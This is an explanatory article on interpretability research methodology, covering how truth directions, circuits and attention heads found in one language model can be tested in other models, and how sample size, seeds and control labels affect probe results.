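# Checking whether interpretability results hold beyond one model: sample size, model scale and a second model family

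## Interpretability results and the models they are about

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from what happens inside it. Developers choose a language model's architecture, training text and training procedure. Training then sets the values of millions or billions of parameters, and nobody decides what those parameters will compute. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to work out what they compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as knowledge of a network's mechanisms that lets someone predict its behaviour or reach another practical goal, such as controlling it.

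In much interpretability work, researchers measure something in one model, often a small one, and state a conclusion about language models in general. The conclusion may well be true, but further measurements of the same model can't settle whether it holds for models that nobody measured.

### A direction for "this statement is true"

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors and adds something to them. The running sum, one vector per token, is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

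$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, with a normalisation step left out. The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel and moves information between tokens. The MLP part transforms each token's vector on its own. The values that all these vectors take on a particular text are the model's activations.

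Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked in these activations for the truth or falsehood of simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They studied Meta's LLaMA-2 family of models and used activation patching to find out where to look. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model a prompt that ended with a true statement about Toronto and saved every activation. Then they ran the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", which makes the statement false, and swapped in the saved activations one token and one layer at a time. After each swap they recorded how far the model's answer had moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Swaps affected the answer in three places: at the name of the city, at the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. The full stop is of particular interest because the statement is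 complete by then and the model has not yet begun to answer.

They then took the residual stream at the full stop for many statements and averaged it, once over the true ones ($\mu^+$) and once over the false ones ($\mu^-$). The difference,

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-,$$

is a vector in the residual stream, and researchers call such a vector a direction. It supports several experiments.

A probe classifies a new activation $x$ by multiplying it by the direction $\theta$ and mapping the result to a number between 0 and 1, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{T}x)$, which serves as a score for "true". Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") classified statements about the meaning of Spanish words with over 95 per cent accuracy in both the 13-billion and the 70-billion model, so what the probes picked up was not specific to numbers.

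Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model runs. If $\theta$ carries truth, adding it over a false statement should make the model answer "TRUE". Ablation takes the direction away, by subtracting from each activation its component along $\theta$:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^{T}\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^{2}}\,\theta.$$

Researchers also ablate whole components, such as attention heads, by setting each component's output to zero or to its average over a set of texts.

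A circuit is larger than a direction: it is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. A circuit for truth would include the heads and MLPs that write $\theta$ at the full stop and the later ones that read it when the model answers. Marks and Tegmark found the direction but did not trace the circuit.

### Reading a property out, and changing behaviour with it

A probe result shows that a property can be read from the model's activations. A causal test, such as steering, ablation or patching, shows that changing the activations changes the model's behavior. Researchers get one result without the other more often than one might expect.

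Marks and Tegmark measured steering as a share of the largest change one could hope for. Let $PD$ be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The effect on false statements is

$$\frac{PD^-_{*} - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-},$$

where $PD^-$ is the value for false statements, $PD^+$ the value for true ones, and $PD^-_{*}$ the value for false statements after steering. Zero means that steering did nothing. One means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it does real truths. They compared $\theta$ with the direction from logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear probe, and tested both on the Spanish statements. The figures below are for directions fitted on statements about cities.

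| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The two directions have very similar accuracy as probes on these statements, but they differ in how strongly they steer the model. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means direction steers about six times as strongly as the other from false to true. In the 70-billion-parameter model the difference almost disappears, and from true to false the other direction is stronger. The finding that the difference in means gives the more causal direction is therefore strong for the smaller model but weak for the larger one, even though both come from the same developer and model family.

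Barez and colleagues give two main reasons why a property that a probe can read may play no causal part. The probe may have found something that merely correlates with the property, or later layers may never use it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) has a clear case of the first. Probes fitted on plain factual statements were near perfect from layer 4 onwards. On the same kind of statement with a "not" in it, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they separated true from false almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. (AUROC is the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one, and 0.5 is guessing.) A probe for something like "these two words belong together" would behave this way, since "Paris" and "France" belong together whether or not the sentence contains a "not".

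Causal tests can also mislead. Marks and Tegmark also fitted a direction on text that states no facts and differs only in whether the last word is likely. Steering with this direction had an effect of 0.70 from false to true in the 13-billion-parameter model. They suspect this is because likelihood and truth are closely correlated (0.95) in the Spanish statements. Steering therefore showed that the direction affects the model's answer, but not what the direction represents. Ablation can instead understate a direction's role. Barez and colleagues point out that behaviour may survive the removal of a direction because the model holds the same information elsewhere.

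### The studied model and the described model

The studied model is the model that researchers measured. The described model is the model, or group of models, that their conclusion is about. For Marks and Tegmark, the studied models are three sizes of LLaMA-2, and the described models are language models "at sufficient scale". They acknowledge as a limitation that some of their results may not apply outside the LLaMA-2 family.

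The distance is greater for one of the best-known results in the field. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model had to supply the next word after an opening like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right word is "Mary", the indirect object, which can be found by listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced the model's computation backwards from its output and found 26 heads, in 7 classes, that do roughly this. Some heads detect the repeated name, others stop later heads from attending to it, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. To check this circuit, they replaced the activity of everything outside it with averages. They also found "backup" heads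 that copy the name only after the regular name movers are ablated, an example of the redundancy that makes ablation results hard to interpret.

Few studies explain a behaviour of a language model in this much detail. The abstract presents the work as evidence that "a mechanistic understanding of large ML models is feasible". The experiments support the narrower claim that these heads do the task in GPT-2 small, though the circuit failed the hardest of the checks that Wang and colleagues set for it. The paper does not claim that other models contain the same circuit, but readers easily assume that they do. The abstract's claim that the method will work on large models is based on one success in a small model, on a task that the researchers chose partly because a simple algorithm solves it. That success is some evidence for the claim, but the researchers would have got the same result even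 if the method failed on a model ten times the size.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks which other models share a circuit found in GPT-2, and what would justify saying so. Trott compares interpretability with psychology, where researchers test a sample of people to learn about a population. Interpretability researchers usually study a sample of one model, and they haven't agreed on what the population is or what would represent it.

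### Prompts, runs and models

A study can test a large sample of sentences on only one model. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, and it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of them. That is strong evidence of how GPT-2 small behaves on sentences from those templates, but it doesn't show whether other models behave the same way.

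Sample size can also mean the number of runs, which falls between the number of prompts and the number of models. A new run may repeat the analysis on a fixed model, for instance by refitting a probe on a fresh split of the data, or it may repeat the training with a new seed, the random start that fixes such things as the initial parameters and the order of the data. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a project that retrained the language model BERT from many seeds, explains why repeating the training matters by distinguishing a finding about one "artifact", the particular file of parameters that everybody downloads, from a finding about the procedure that produced it.

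Error bars over prompts do not include variation between training runs. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), increasing a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples changed the test score by −0.010, with an interval from −0.020 to −0.001. That would normally count as a real effect, but it disappeared after retraining with three new seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was roughly twice the error bar that papers normally quote. A mean over runs can also mislead. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) includes a recipe whose runs differ only in the seed and sometimes fail outright, so the recipe almost never produces a model that scores near the mean. These are all scores of fine-tuned models, so how much directions and circuits vary between runs has to be measured separately.

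A little arithmetic shows how the sample sizes combine. Suppose a researcher measures an effect in $M$ models, with $R$ runs of each and $N$ prompts per run, and suppose the models are independent draws from the population of interest. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{MR} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{MRN},$$

where the three $\sigma$ are the spread between models, between runs of one model, and between prompts. Take invented but plausible values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. With one model, one run and 100 prompts the standard error is 0.229. With 10,000 prompts it is 0.224. A researcher who looked only at the spread over those 10,000 prompts would report 0.005, which is about 45 times too small for a statement about models in general. Five models with 100 prompts each bring it down to 0.10, at a twentieth of the number of prompts. (Real models share data and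 recipes and are far from independent, so five of them are worth less than this.) If the described model is the studied model, the first two terms drop out and 0.005 is the right figure. The same data can be ample for one conclusion and nearly worthless for another.

A study's sample size also depends on what counts as a model. Trott examined four sizes of Pythia, a suite of small open models, with nine seeds for each size. That sample can be counted as 36 sets of parameters, four sizes, or one family.

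### How alike should one expect models to be?

Whether a result from one model holds for others depends on how similar the networks are internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave the hypothesis that they are similar its usual name, universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The evidence was that four image classifiers all had units that respond to curves and units that respond to a boundary between coarse and fine texture. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. The main risk they named was that two units can be highly correlated but detect different things, such as fur and dogs.

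They also described what research would look like under each answer. If universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features, and they could use any model to do it, with small models being by far the cheapest. If universality is mostly false, what researchers learn about a circuit in GPT-2 small applies only to that model. They would have to work directly on the few models that matter most to society and, in the words of Olah and colleagues, "hope they stop changing every year". If the truth is somewhere in between, some lessons transfer and others have to be learned from scratch. Researchers could then use a small model to form hypotheses, some of which will hold elsewhere, but they couldn't tell which ones from that model alone.

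The truth direction seems to be a case of the middle kind. We have reason to expect something like it in many models. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy transformer on data in which true statements tend to occur near other true statements and false near false. Separating the two helps such a model predict the next words, and it learned to separate them along a line. The same separation would help any model that learns from text with this property. Some of the structure does recur across models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) covers fourteen small models from six families, with a separate truth direction for each category of fact. The way these directions lie relative to one another agreed in all 91 pairs of models, with an average agreement of 0.80 after correction for measurement noise. But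 *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that some language models have no consistent truth direction, and that the more capable ones represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated. A researcher who started with a weak model could therefore have concluded that language models have no truth direction.

Barez and colleagues judge the wider evidence similarly. They see fair support for the idea that computational patterns recur across models, but less for the stronger idea that internal representations converge on one form. Recent work has found that the similarity measures used to support the stronger idea are fragile.

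### The order of the checks

In the middle case, the only way to learn whether a result transfers is to test it, and the tests have a sensible order. The researcher first has to write down what should hold in another model, because two models can correspond in several ways, and head 9 of layer 9 in one network has no counterpart by that number in the next. The next step is to use enough prompts and repeated runs in the first model, which takes little effort and removes spurious results. The researcher then tests a larger model of the same family. It shares the developer, the architecture and most of the training recipe, so a failure there points to scale. A model from another family differs in nearly everything at once, so it is a harder test and a failure there is harder to explain. Both the probe and the causal test therefore need repeating in it, under conditions that give the second model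 a fair chance. Only after that is it worth asking whether a direction found in one model works in another, what a disagreement means, and how far results from two, three or a dozen models support conclusions about a model nobody has studied.

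## Stating what should hold in another model

The finding "model M represents truth at layer 14" is too vague to test in a second model, N. If M has 32 layers and N has 48, layer 14 is at a different relative depth in each. "Represents" could mean that a probe can read truth from the activations, or that the model relies on what the probe reads. The finding also doesn't specify how accurate the probe would have to be, so almost any result in N could be counted as confirmation. Before measuring anything in N, the researcher needs to decide what should correspond between the two models and which result would count as a failure.

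### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott points out that head numbers don't match even between two models with the same architecture and training data, because the order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary. A claim that two models have "the same" circuit therefore has to rest on something other than head numbers. Neuroscientists have a similar problem because individual nervous systems differ, so they group cells by gene expression, function, timing of activity and connections. Trott proposes five comparable ways that language models can correspond. In the example claims below, X and Y stand for functions a head might perform, such as attending to the previous token.

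| Kind | What the models share | Example claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A component that does the same job, wherever it sits | All the models have heads that perform X |
| Positional | The component's place, as a layer number or as a share of the depth | Heads that perform X sit halfway through the layers |
| Developmental | The point in training at which the component appears | Heads that perform X appear after 2 billion tokens |
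| Relational | The component's connections to other components | Heads that perform X sit one layer after heads that perform Y |
| Configurational | A geometric arrangement of weights or activations | Heads that perform X occupy the same region of weight space |

A finding can hold in one of these ways and fail in another, so each needs its own claim. Functional correspondence is the minimum, and Trott thinks it is probably the only kind two circuits need to count as doing the same thing. The other kinds add confidence. For example, two circuits that do the same job are more plausibly the same mechanism, rather than two solutions to one problem, if they also appear at the same point in training.

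Trott's best example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Such heads appear in models of various sizes, at similar points in training and at similar relative depths. They also work with a head that attends to the previous token, but this is true by definition, because researchers would not call a head part of an induction circuit if it lacked such a partner. This part of the claim could not have failed in any model, so it adds no evidence.

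### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott tested position and timing on the heads that attend to the previous token. He chose them because their behaviour is simple and helps with predicting the next word, so that even very small models should have them. For a head $h$ and a sentence of $n$ tokens he calculated

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1),$$

where $A_h(i,j)$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$. A head with $R_h = 1$ attends only to the previous token. The sentences came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. He measured the 36 Pythia models (nine seeds each with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) at 16 points in training, most of them within the first 1,000 steps.

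The timing was very regular. In all four sizes strong previous-token attention appeared at around 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens of the 300 billion in the full training run. One curve, with the logarithm of the training step as its only input, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation across all the models. The larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those of two different sizes 0.95. (Any two curves that stay flat and then rise once will correlate highly, so the shared onset is better evidence than these correlations.)

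Position was much less regular. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. There was little agreement between sizes beyond some sign of a peak in the middle layers. The claim "The previous-token head is in layer 3" would therefore have been false in another seed of the same model, while a claim about timing with a reasonable tolerance would have held at all four sizes.

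It is less clear how widely the timing claim applies. The Pythia models all process the same number of tokens in 1,000 steps, so the study can't separate the effect of steps from that of tokens. They also share their training data, so the study gives no direct evidence about a family with a different recipe. The main limitation Trott names is that he measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. The experiment doesn't show that removing these heads would have the same effect in all 36 models, or any effect at all.

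### Words with two meanings

A follow-up did include a causal test. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models separate the meanings of an ambiguous word, as in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They measured the distance between a model's vectors for "lamb" in the two sentences. Over 504 such pairs, they checked how well the distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two uses of the word are. Distances from the 14-million-parameter model explained 15 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and those from the 410-million-parameter model explained 52 per cent.

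The adjective determines which meaning of "lamb" is right, so heads that attend from "lamb" to "marinated" are natural candidates for the mechanism. In the main 14-million-parameter model, two heads in layer 3 stood out. Rivière and Trott repeated this analysis on nine other seeds at the same size. In every seed, attention to the adjective changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in roughly half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

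This apparent replication of the earlier result may partly reflect attention to the previous token in both studies. The adjective comes directly before the noun in these sentences, so a plain previous-token head gets a high score without doing anything specific to ambiguity. Rivière and Trott checked for this by separating the two words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two heads then attended mainly to "of", while the other still attended to the adjective. When the word that settles the meaning was a verb, neither head attended to it reliably. The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that passed both tests. On attention alone, these heads fit the description "disambiguation head" better than those in the smaller model where the search began.

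For the causal test, Rivière and Trott disabled the chosen heads by setting to zero the two weight matrices that determine where a head attends. As a comparison, they disabled other heads in the same layers. In the smaller model, disabling the chosen heads clearly reduced the match with human ratings. In the larger model, the average reduction across layers was about thirty times smaller. At layer 24, whose vectors match the human ratings best, disabling the chosen heads reduced the match no more than disabling the comparison heads did. They suggest that the larger model, which has 16 times as many heads, has other heads that do overlapping work.

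Whether the causal claim holds in the larger model depends on the criterion, which the finding itself doesn't specify. The claim passes if any statistically significant effect averaged over layers is enough, but fails if the test uses the best layer or requires an effect even a tenth as large as in the small model. All of these criteria are defensible. Rivière and Trott report both results, but a researcher who chose the criterion after seeing the data could have reported either one alone. This is the best reason to write down the criterion in advance.

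### How specific the claim should be

Two networks can run the same algorithm but build it from different parts. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) gave an early demonstration of this in *A Toy Model of Universality*, where they trained very small networks on group operations. One of the groups consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings, $a$ and $b$, and has to output the single reordering $ab$ that combines them.

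One can assign each reordering a matrix $\rho(a)$ in such a way that multiplying matrices matches combining reorderings, $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation, and each group has a limited number of basic ones from which all others can be built. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network turns its two inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and scores every possible answer $c$ by

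$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1}),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ is the reordering that undoes $c$. The score is highest when $c = ab$, the right answer. A network can use one basic representation or add up the scores from several.

The network analysed in most detail used two representations, called "sign" and "standard". Together they explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in its output scores. Removing the part of the hidden layer that carried the standard representation of $ab$ raised the network's error from almost zero to well above the level of random guessing. By the usual criteria, this was a thorough explanation of one network, supported by causal tests.

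Chughtai and colleagues then trained the same network from 50 seeds. The sign and standard representations were the most common, but some networks learned others, and the number of representations learned also varied. The researchers next tested seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds of each combination, and concluded that all the networks used the algorithm but differed in the representations they learned. They call this evidence for weak universality (models share general principles) and against strong universality (models share the same features and circuits).

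Someone who had studied only the first network could have claimed either that it uses the standard representation or that it multiplies matrices from some basic representation. A network trained from a second seed can contradict the more specific claim and still fit the more general one. But the general claim doesn't identify which part of a new network to ablate, so it makes sense to write down both and test them separately. The networks had a single hidden layer and an exact mathematical task, and Chughtai and colleagues did not test whether their results apply to larger models with practical tasks.

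### What kind of evidence the claim needs

The word "represents" is ambiguous in another way. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims by the three levels of evidence in computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

The first two levels, association and intervention, correspond to probes and causal tests. An associational claim is that a probe can decode refusal from the activations $h$. An interventional claim is about the difference between the normal behaviour $p(y)$ and $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$, where $do$ means that the experimenter sets $h$ to a chosen value $\tilde h$. A positive result shows that this change alters refusal under the conditions of the test, but not that it acts on the only mechanism or that the effect will survive a new kind of jailbreak. A counterfactual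 claim is that a particular change to the activations would have made the model refuse one particular prompt that it complied with.

Joshi and colleagues read verbs such as "represents", "encodes" and "computes" as counterfactual claims, which neither a probe nor an average steering effect can establish. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. That figure is rough because a language model did the main annotation, and seven models that repeated it agreed only moderately. Discounting conventional phrases also lowers the share from 53.5 to 47 per cent. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording, not whether the findings are right.

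Loose wording causes a practical problem for replication. Suppose a paper reports only a probe result but describes it as "the model encodes truth". Another group steers a second model along its truth direction and finds no effect. The two groups appear to disagree, but the second group didn't test what the first measured.

Even an interventional claim with careful wording is about one setting. Causal inference has a formal name, transportability, for the question of when a causal effect found in one setting holds in another. Joshi and colleagues think that interpretability has largely not taken up the tools for answering it. A simple case shows how they work. Suppose that steering model M moves its answers by 0.8 on plain statements and by 0.2 on statements with a "not" in them (invented numbers). On a test set with 90 per cent plain statements the average effect is 0.74. If a new test set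 differs only in its mix of statements, the effect there is

$$E^{*} = \sum_z E(z)\,P^{*}(z),$$

where $E(z)$ is the effect on statements of type $z$ and $P^{*}(z)$ is the share of that type in the new set. With half the statements negated, $E^{*}$ is 0.5, and nobody has to run a new experiment to know it.

The layers that turn the activation into an answer differ between M and N, so $E(z)$ may differ too, and reweighting the results from M would not correct for that. The effect has to be measured in N, because whether both models process the direction in the same way is the point in dispute. The intervention also has to be redefined, since a vector from M's residual stream has no meaning in N's. The usual solution is to specify a procedure, such as taking the difference in means, and run it separately in each model.

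### Does a finding have to generalise?

Trott considers the objection that interpretability only aims to describe individual models. He accepts that generalisation is no concern if this is right, but doubts that it describes the field, where researchers have often named universal circuits as a goal. He also answers a related objection, that automated tools will soon find the circuits in every new model and make extrapolation unnecessary. He replies that researchers would then have many separate results and would still need concepts for saying how the models resemble each other or differ.

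The objection is sound for some projects. Someone who audits a particular model before its release needs to know about that model, which is also the one they study. But the objection doesn't apply to a paper that measures one model and draws a conclusion about language models in general. If automation made it easy to analyze every model, predictions about unseen ones would be less valuable, as the objection assumes. Someone would still have to specify what counts as finding the same circuit again, and the five kinds of correspondence are meant to help with that.

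### One sentence, four claims

The researcher can now split "Model M represents truth at layer 14" into a claim about position and claims about function. Layer 14 of 32 is at 44 per cent of M's depth, which corresponds to layer 21 of N's 48. Allowing a tenth of the depth on either side, the researcher predicts that the best layer in N will be one of layers 17 to 25. The Pythia results are a reason to keep this prediction separate. Position varied even between seeds, so a wrong prediction about position shouldn't be enough to reject the claims about function.

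The rest becomes four claims, ordered from weakest to strongest. All four are about a single direction that the researcher finds in model N using the same procedure as in model M. The marks are illustrative.

| Claim about N | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| A linear probe can read truth from the activations | AUROC of at least 0.90 on topics absent from the probe's training data |
| The probe reads truth and not something that merely goes with it | AUROC of at least 0.80 on negated statements, and the same where likely wording and truth disagree |
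| Adding the direction changes N's answers | Steering effect of at least 0.40 from false to true, and at most 0.10 for each of 20 control directions |
| N relies on the direction when it answers | Ablating it removes at least half of N's accuracy above chance, and ablating a control direction at most a tenth |

Control directions are random or unrelated directions of the same size. They show whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. The first two claims are associational and the last two are interventional. A direction has to pass each test before moving to the next, because a later test can't replace an earlier one. Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely wording would easily meet the threshold for steering, although they fitted it on text that contained no facts. The probes that reversed their labels on negated statements would pass the first test and fail the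 second.

Each threshold should have a reason. It can be based on the result in the first model. For example, 0.40 is about half of the 0.77 that Marks and Tegmark found for the difference-in-means direction in their 13-billion-parameter model. By that threshold, the difference-in-means direction would also pass in their 70-billion-parameter model, but the logistic-regression direction would fail in the 13-billion-parameter one. A threshold can also be based on how the finding will be used. A developer who wants to use the probe as a lie detector may need an AUROC far above 0.90, whereas a researcher who only wants to know whether N has anything like a truth direction could accept a lower one.

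The researcher also has to decide in advance how to choose the layer. If each of N's 48 layers had a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, and the layers were independent, at least one would pass 91 per cent of the time. Neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the real figure is lower, but the best of 48 results will still overstate how well that layer does. Choosing the layer on one half of the statements and running the tests on the other half avoids this problem.

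A measurement can also be too imprecise to count as a pass or a failure. A steering effect of 0.45 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.30 to 0.60 is above the mark, but the interval includes values below it. It is safer to call a result undecided unless the whole interval lies above the mark (a pass) or below it (a failure). The plan should also specify what a failure would mean. Failing the steering test would be direct evidence against the claim that the direction changes N's answers. Failing the ablation test is harder to interpret, since N may hold the same information elsewhere, as the larger Pythia model perhaps did.

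None of the four claims explains why N labeled one particular statement true. Joshi and colleagues read "represents" as including counterfactual claims of this kind, but their paper is not entirely clear about what evidence would establish one. One appendix lists patching for an individual prompt as counterfactual evidence, while another says standard activation patching is insufficient because it lacks a model of what stays fixed when the activation changes. Requiring such a model seems too strict for a claim about a vector, since anyone can rerun the same prompt with the vector altered and check N's answer, but it seems right for a claim about truth, because altering the vector may change other things that N computes from the same activations.

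If N passes the first three tests and fails the ablation test, the researcher can write that both models have a direction that tracks the truth of simple statements and can change the answer, but that N has not been shown to rely on it. This claim is more specific than "language models represent truth", and any part of it could turn out to be false of a third model.

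## Collecting enough prompts and repeated runs in the first model

Testing the four claims in N only makes sense if the result from M can be repeated in M. Suppose a study of M would find its effect in only half of the prompt samples it could have used. Even if N is exactly like M, a study of N will then miss the effect half the time, and the researcher can't tell such a miss from a real difference between the models. Repeating the study in M also takes much less work than moving to N, because the code already works on M.

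In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts of the kind that Wang and colleagues used, in which the model has to name the person who receives something, and looked for what distinguished the 61 prompts it got wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of "features". One feature, number 17,491 of 24,576, was on average 56 times as active on failures as on successes. Its published label mentions cryptographic keys, but in these prompts it responded to the phrase "the keys". Keys were one of eight objects that people hand over in the prompts, and the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that phrase.

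Moghadasi and Ghaderi then drew four fresh sets of 300 prompts. The model still failed on at least 75 per cent of the prompts with "the keys", but feature 17,491 never ranked first again. Removing the feature didn't help the model, whose accuracy on these prompts fell from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent. It therefore makes sense to test other models for the failure on "the keys", but not for a "cryptographic keys" mechanism that didn't hold up even in GPT-2 small.

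Few models come with copies trained from other seeds, so a repeated run in M usually means rerunning only the analysis, for instance on new prompts, as here.

### A probe can fit labels that mean nothing

A linear probe has one weight for each dimension of the residual stream, often several thousand in all. With fewer examples than weights, it can usually fit any labels at all, including labels from coin tosses. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out when this stops. (The result usually carries the date of his 1965 paper, and several mathematicians had proved versions of it before him.) Take $m$ points in $d$ dimensions and all $2^m$ ways of sorting them into two classes. The number of ways that a flat boundary through the origin can separate without error is

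$$C(m,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{m-1}{k},$$

provided that the points are in general position, meaning that no $d$ or fewer of them are linearly dependent.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Every labelling that was separable before the new point arrives stays separable with at least one label for that point. If some separating boundary passes exactly through the new point, a tiny tilt puts the point on either side, so both labels work. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(m,d-1)$ such cases, and

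$$C(m+1,d) = C(m,d) + C(m,d-1).$$

Repeating this step gives the sum above.

Dividing the formula by $2^m$ gives the chance that a probe can fit random labels perfectly, which equals the chance of fewer than $d$ heads in $m-1$ tosses of a fair coin. This chance is 1 up to $m = d$ and one half at $m = 2d$. Most probes also have a threshold, which counts as one more dimension. For example, a straight line can separate three points under all 8 possible labelings, and four points under 14 of 16.

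In high dimensions, the share of labellings a probe can fit drops abruptly as the number of examples grows. With 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, a probe can fit any labelling of 4,096 examples and half of the labellings of 8,192. With 2 per cent more than 8,192 examples, it can fit only about 4 per cent of labellings. Many probing studies use a few hundred or a few thousand statements, so a perfect score on the training statements is no evidence about the model.

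Cover also calculated how often a new point is ambiguous, meaning that two error-free boundaries can disagree about its class. For random labels and large $d$, nearly every new point is ambiguous with up to $2d$ examples. By his formulas, about a third are still ambiguous at $4d$, which is over 16,000 examples in the case above. As he acknowledged, this analysis leaves out the tendency of real classes to cluster. Because of that clustering, probes on real data often do well with far fewer examples.

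### Held-out data and control labels

The first remedy is to score the probe on statements it has not seen. *To See or To Please* (2026) demonstrates this with three models that process both images and text. A probe trained to tell whether a model had seen the image reached an accuracy of at least 0.99. The same kind of probe, trained on 1,000 activations with random labels, averaged between 0.478 and 0.486 on held-out activations, and no layer of any model exceeded 0.53. These probes could also memorise little, because a preliminary step reduced each activation to the 128 directions with the most variation. By Cover's formula, a probe in 128 dimensions has practically no chance of fitting 800 random labels, even in training.

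Choosing the best layer can still produce a good score by luck. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measured this effect in probes that predicted whether a model's answer to a medical question was correct, using four models and four styles of question. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but the best layer averaged about 0.56 and reached 0.62 in one case. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, which is higher than any of the shuffled scores, but a score of 0.62 from a search over all layers could be due to chance alone. Choosing the layer on separate statements, as in the plan for N, prevents this.

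Held-out data doesn't help when the training and test statements share something that the probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control labels to address this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word has which tag. The probe can also predict them in new sentences, since most of the words there also occur in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control tags.

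| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear, weight matrix restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The five probes are within half a point of each other on the real tags but differ by up to 29 points on the control tags. The table also shows which kinds of regularisation (limits on what a probe can fit) help. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular method at the time, did not help this probe. A much smaller hidden layer worked well. Using fewer training sentences also worked well, apparently because a probe needs more examples to memorise a vocabulary than to learn a grammatical rule. A penalty on large weights worked at the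 right strength, but finding that strength took some searching.

Control labels can change a comparison between layers. The linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy was 97.2 on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to read there. A comparison between two models can mislead in the same way.

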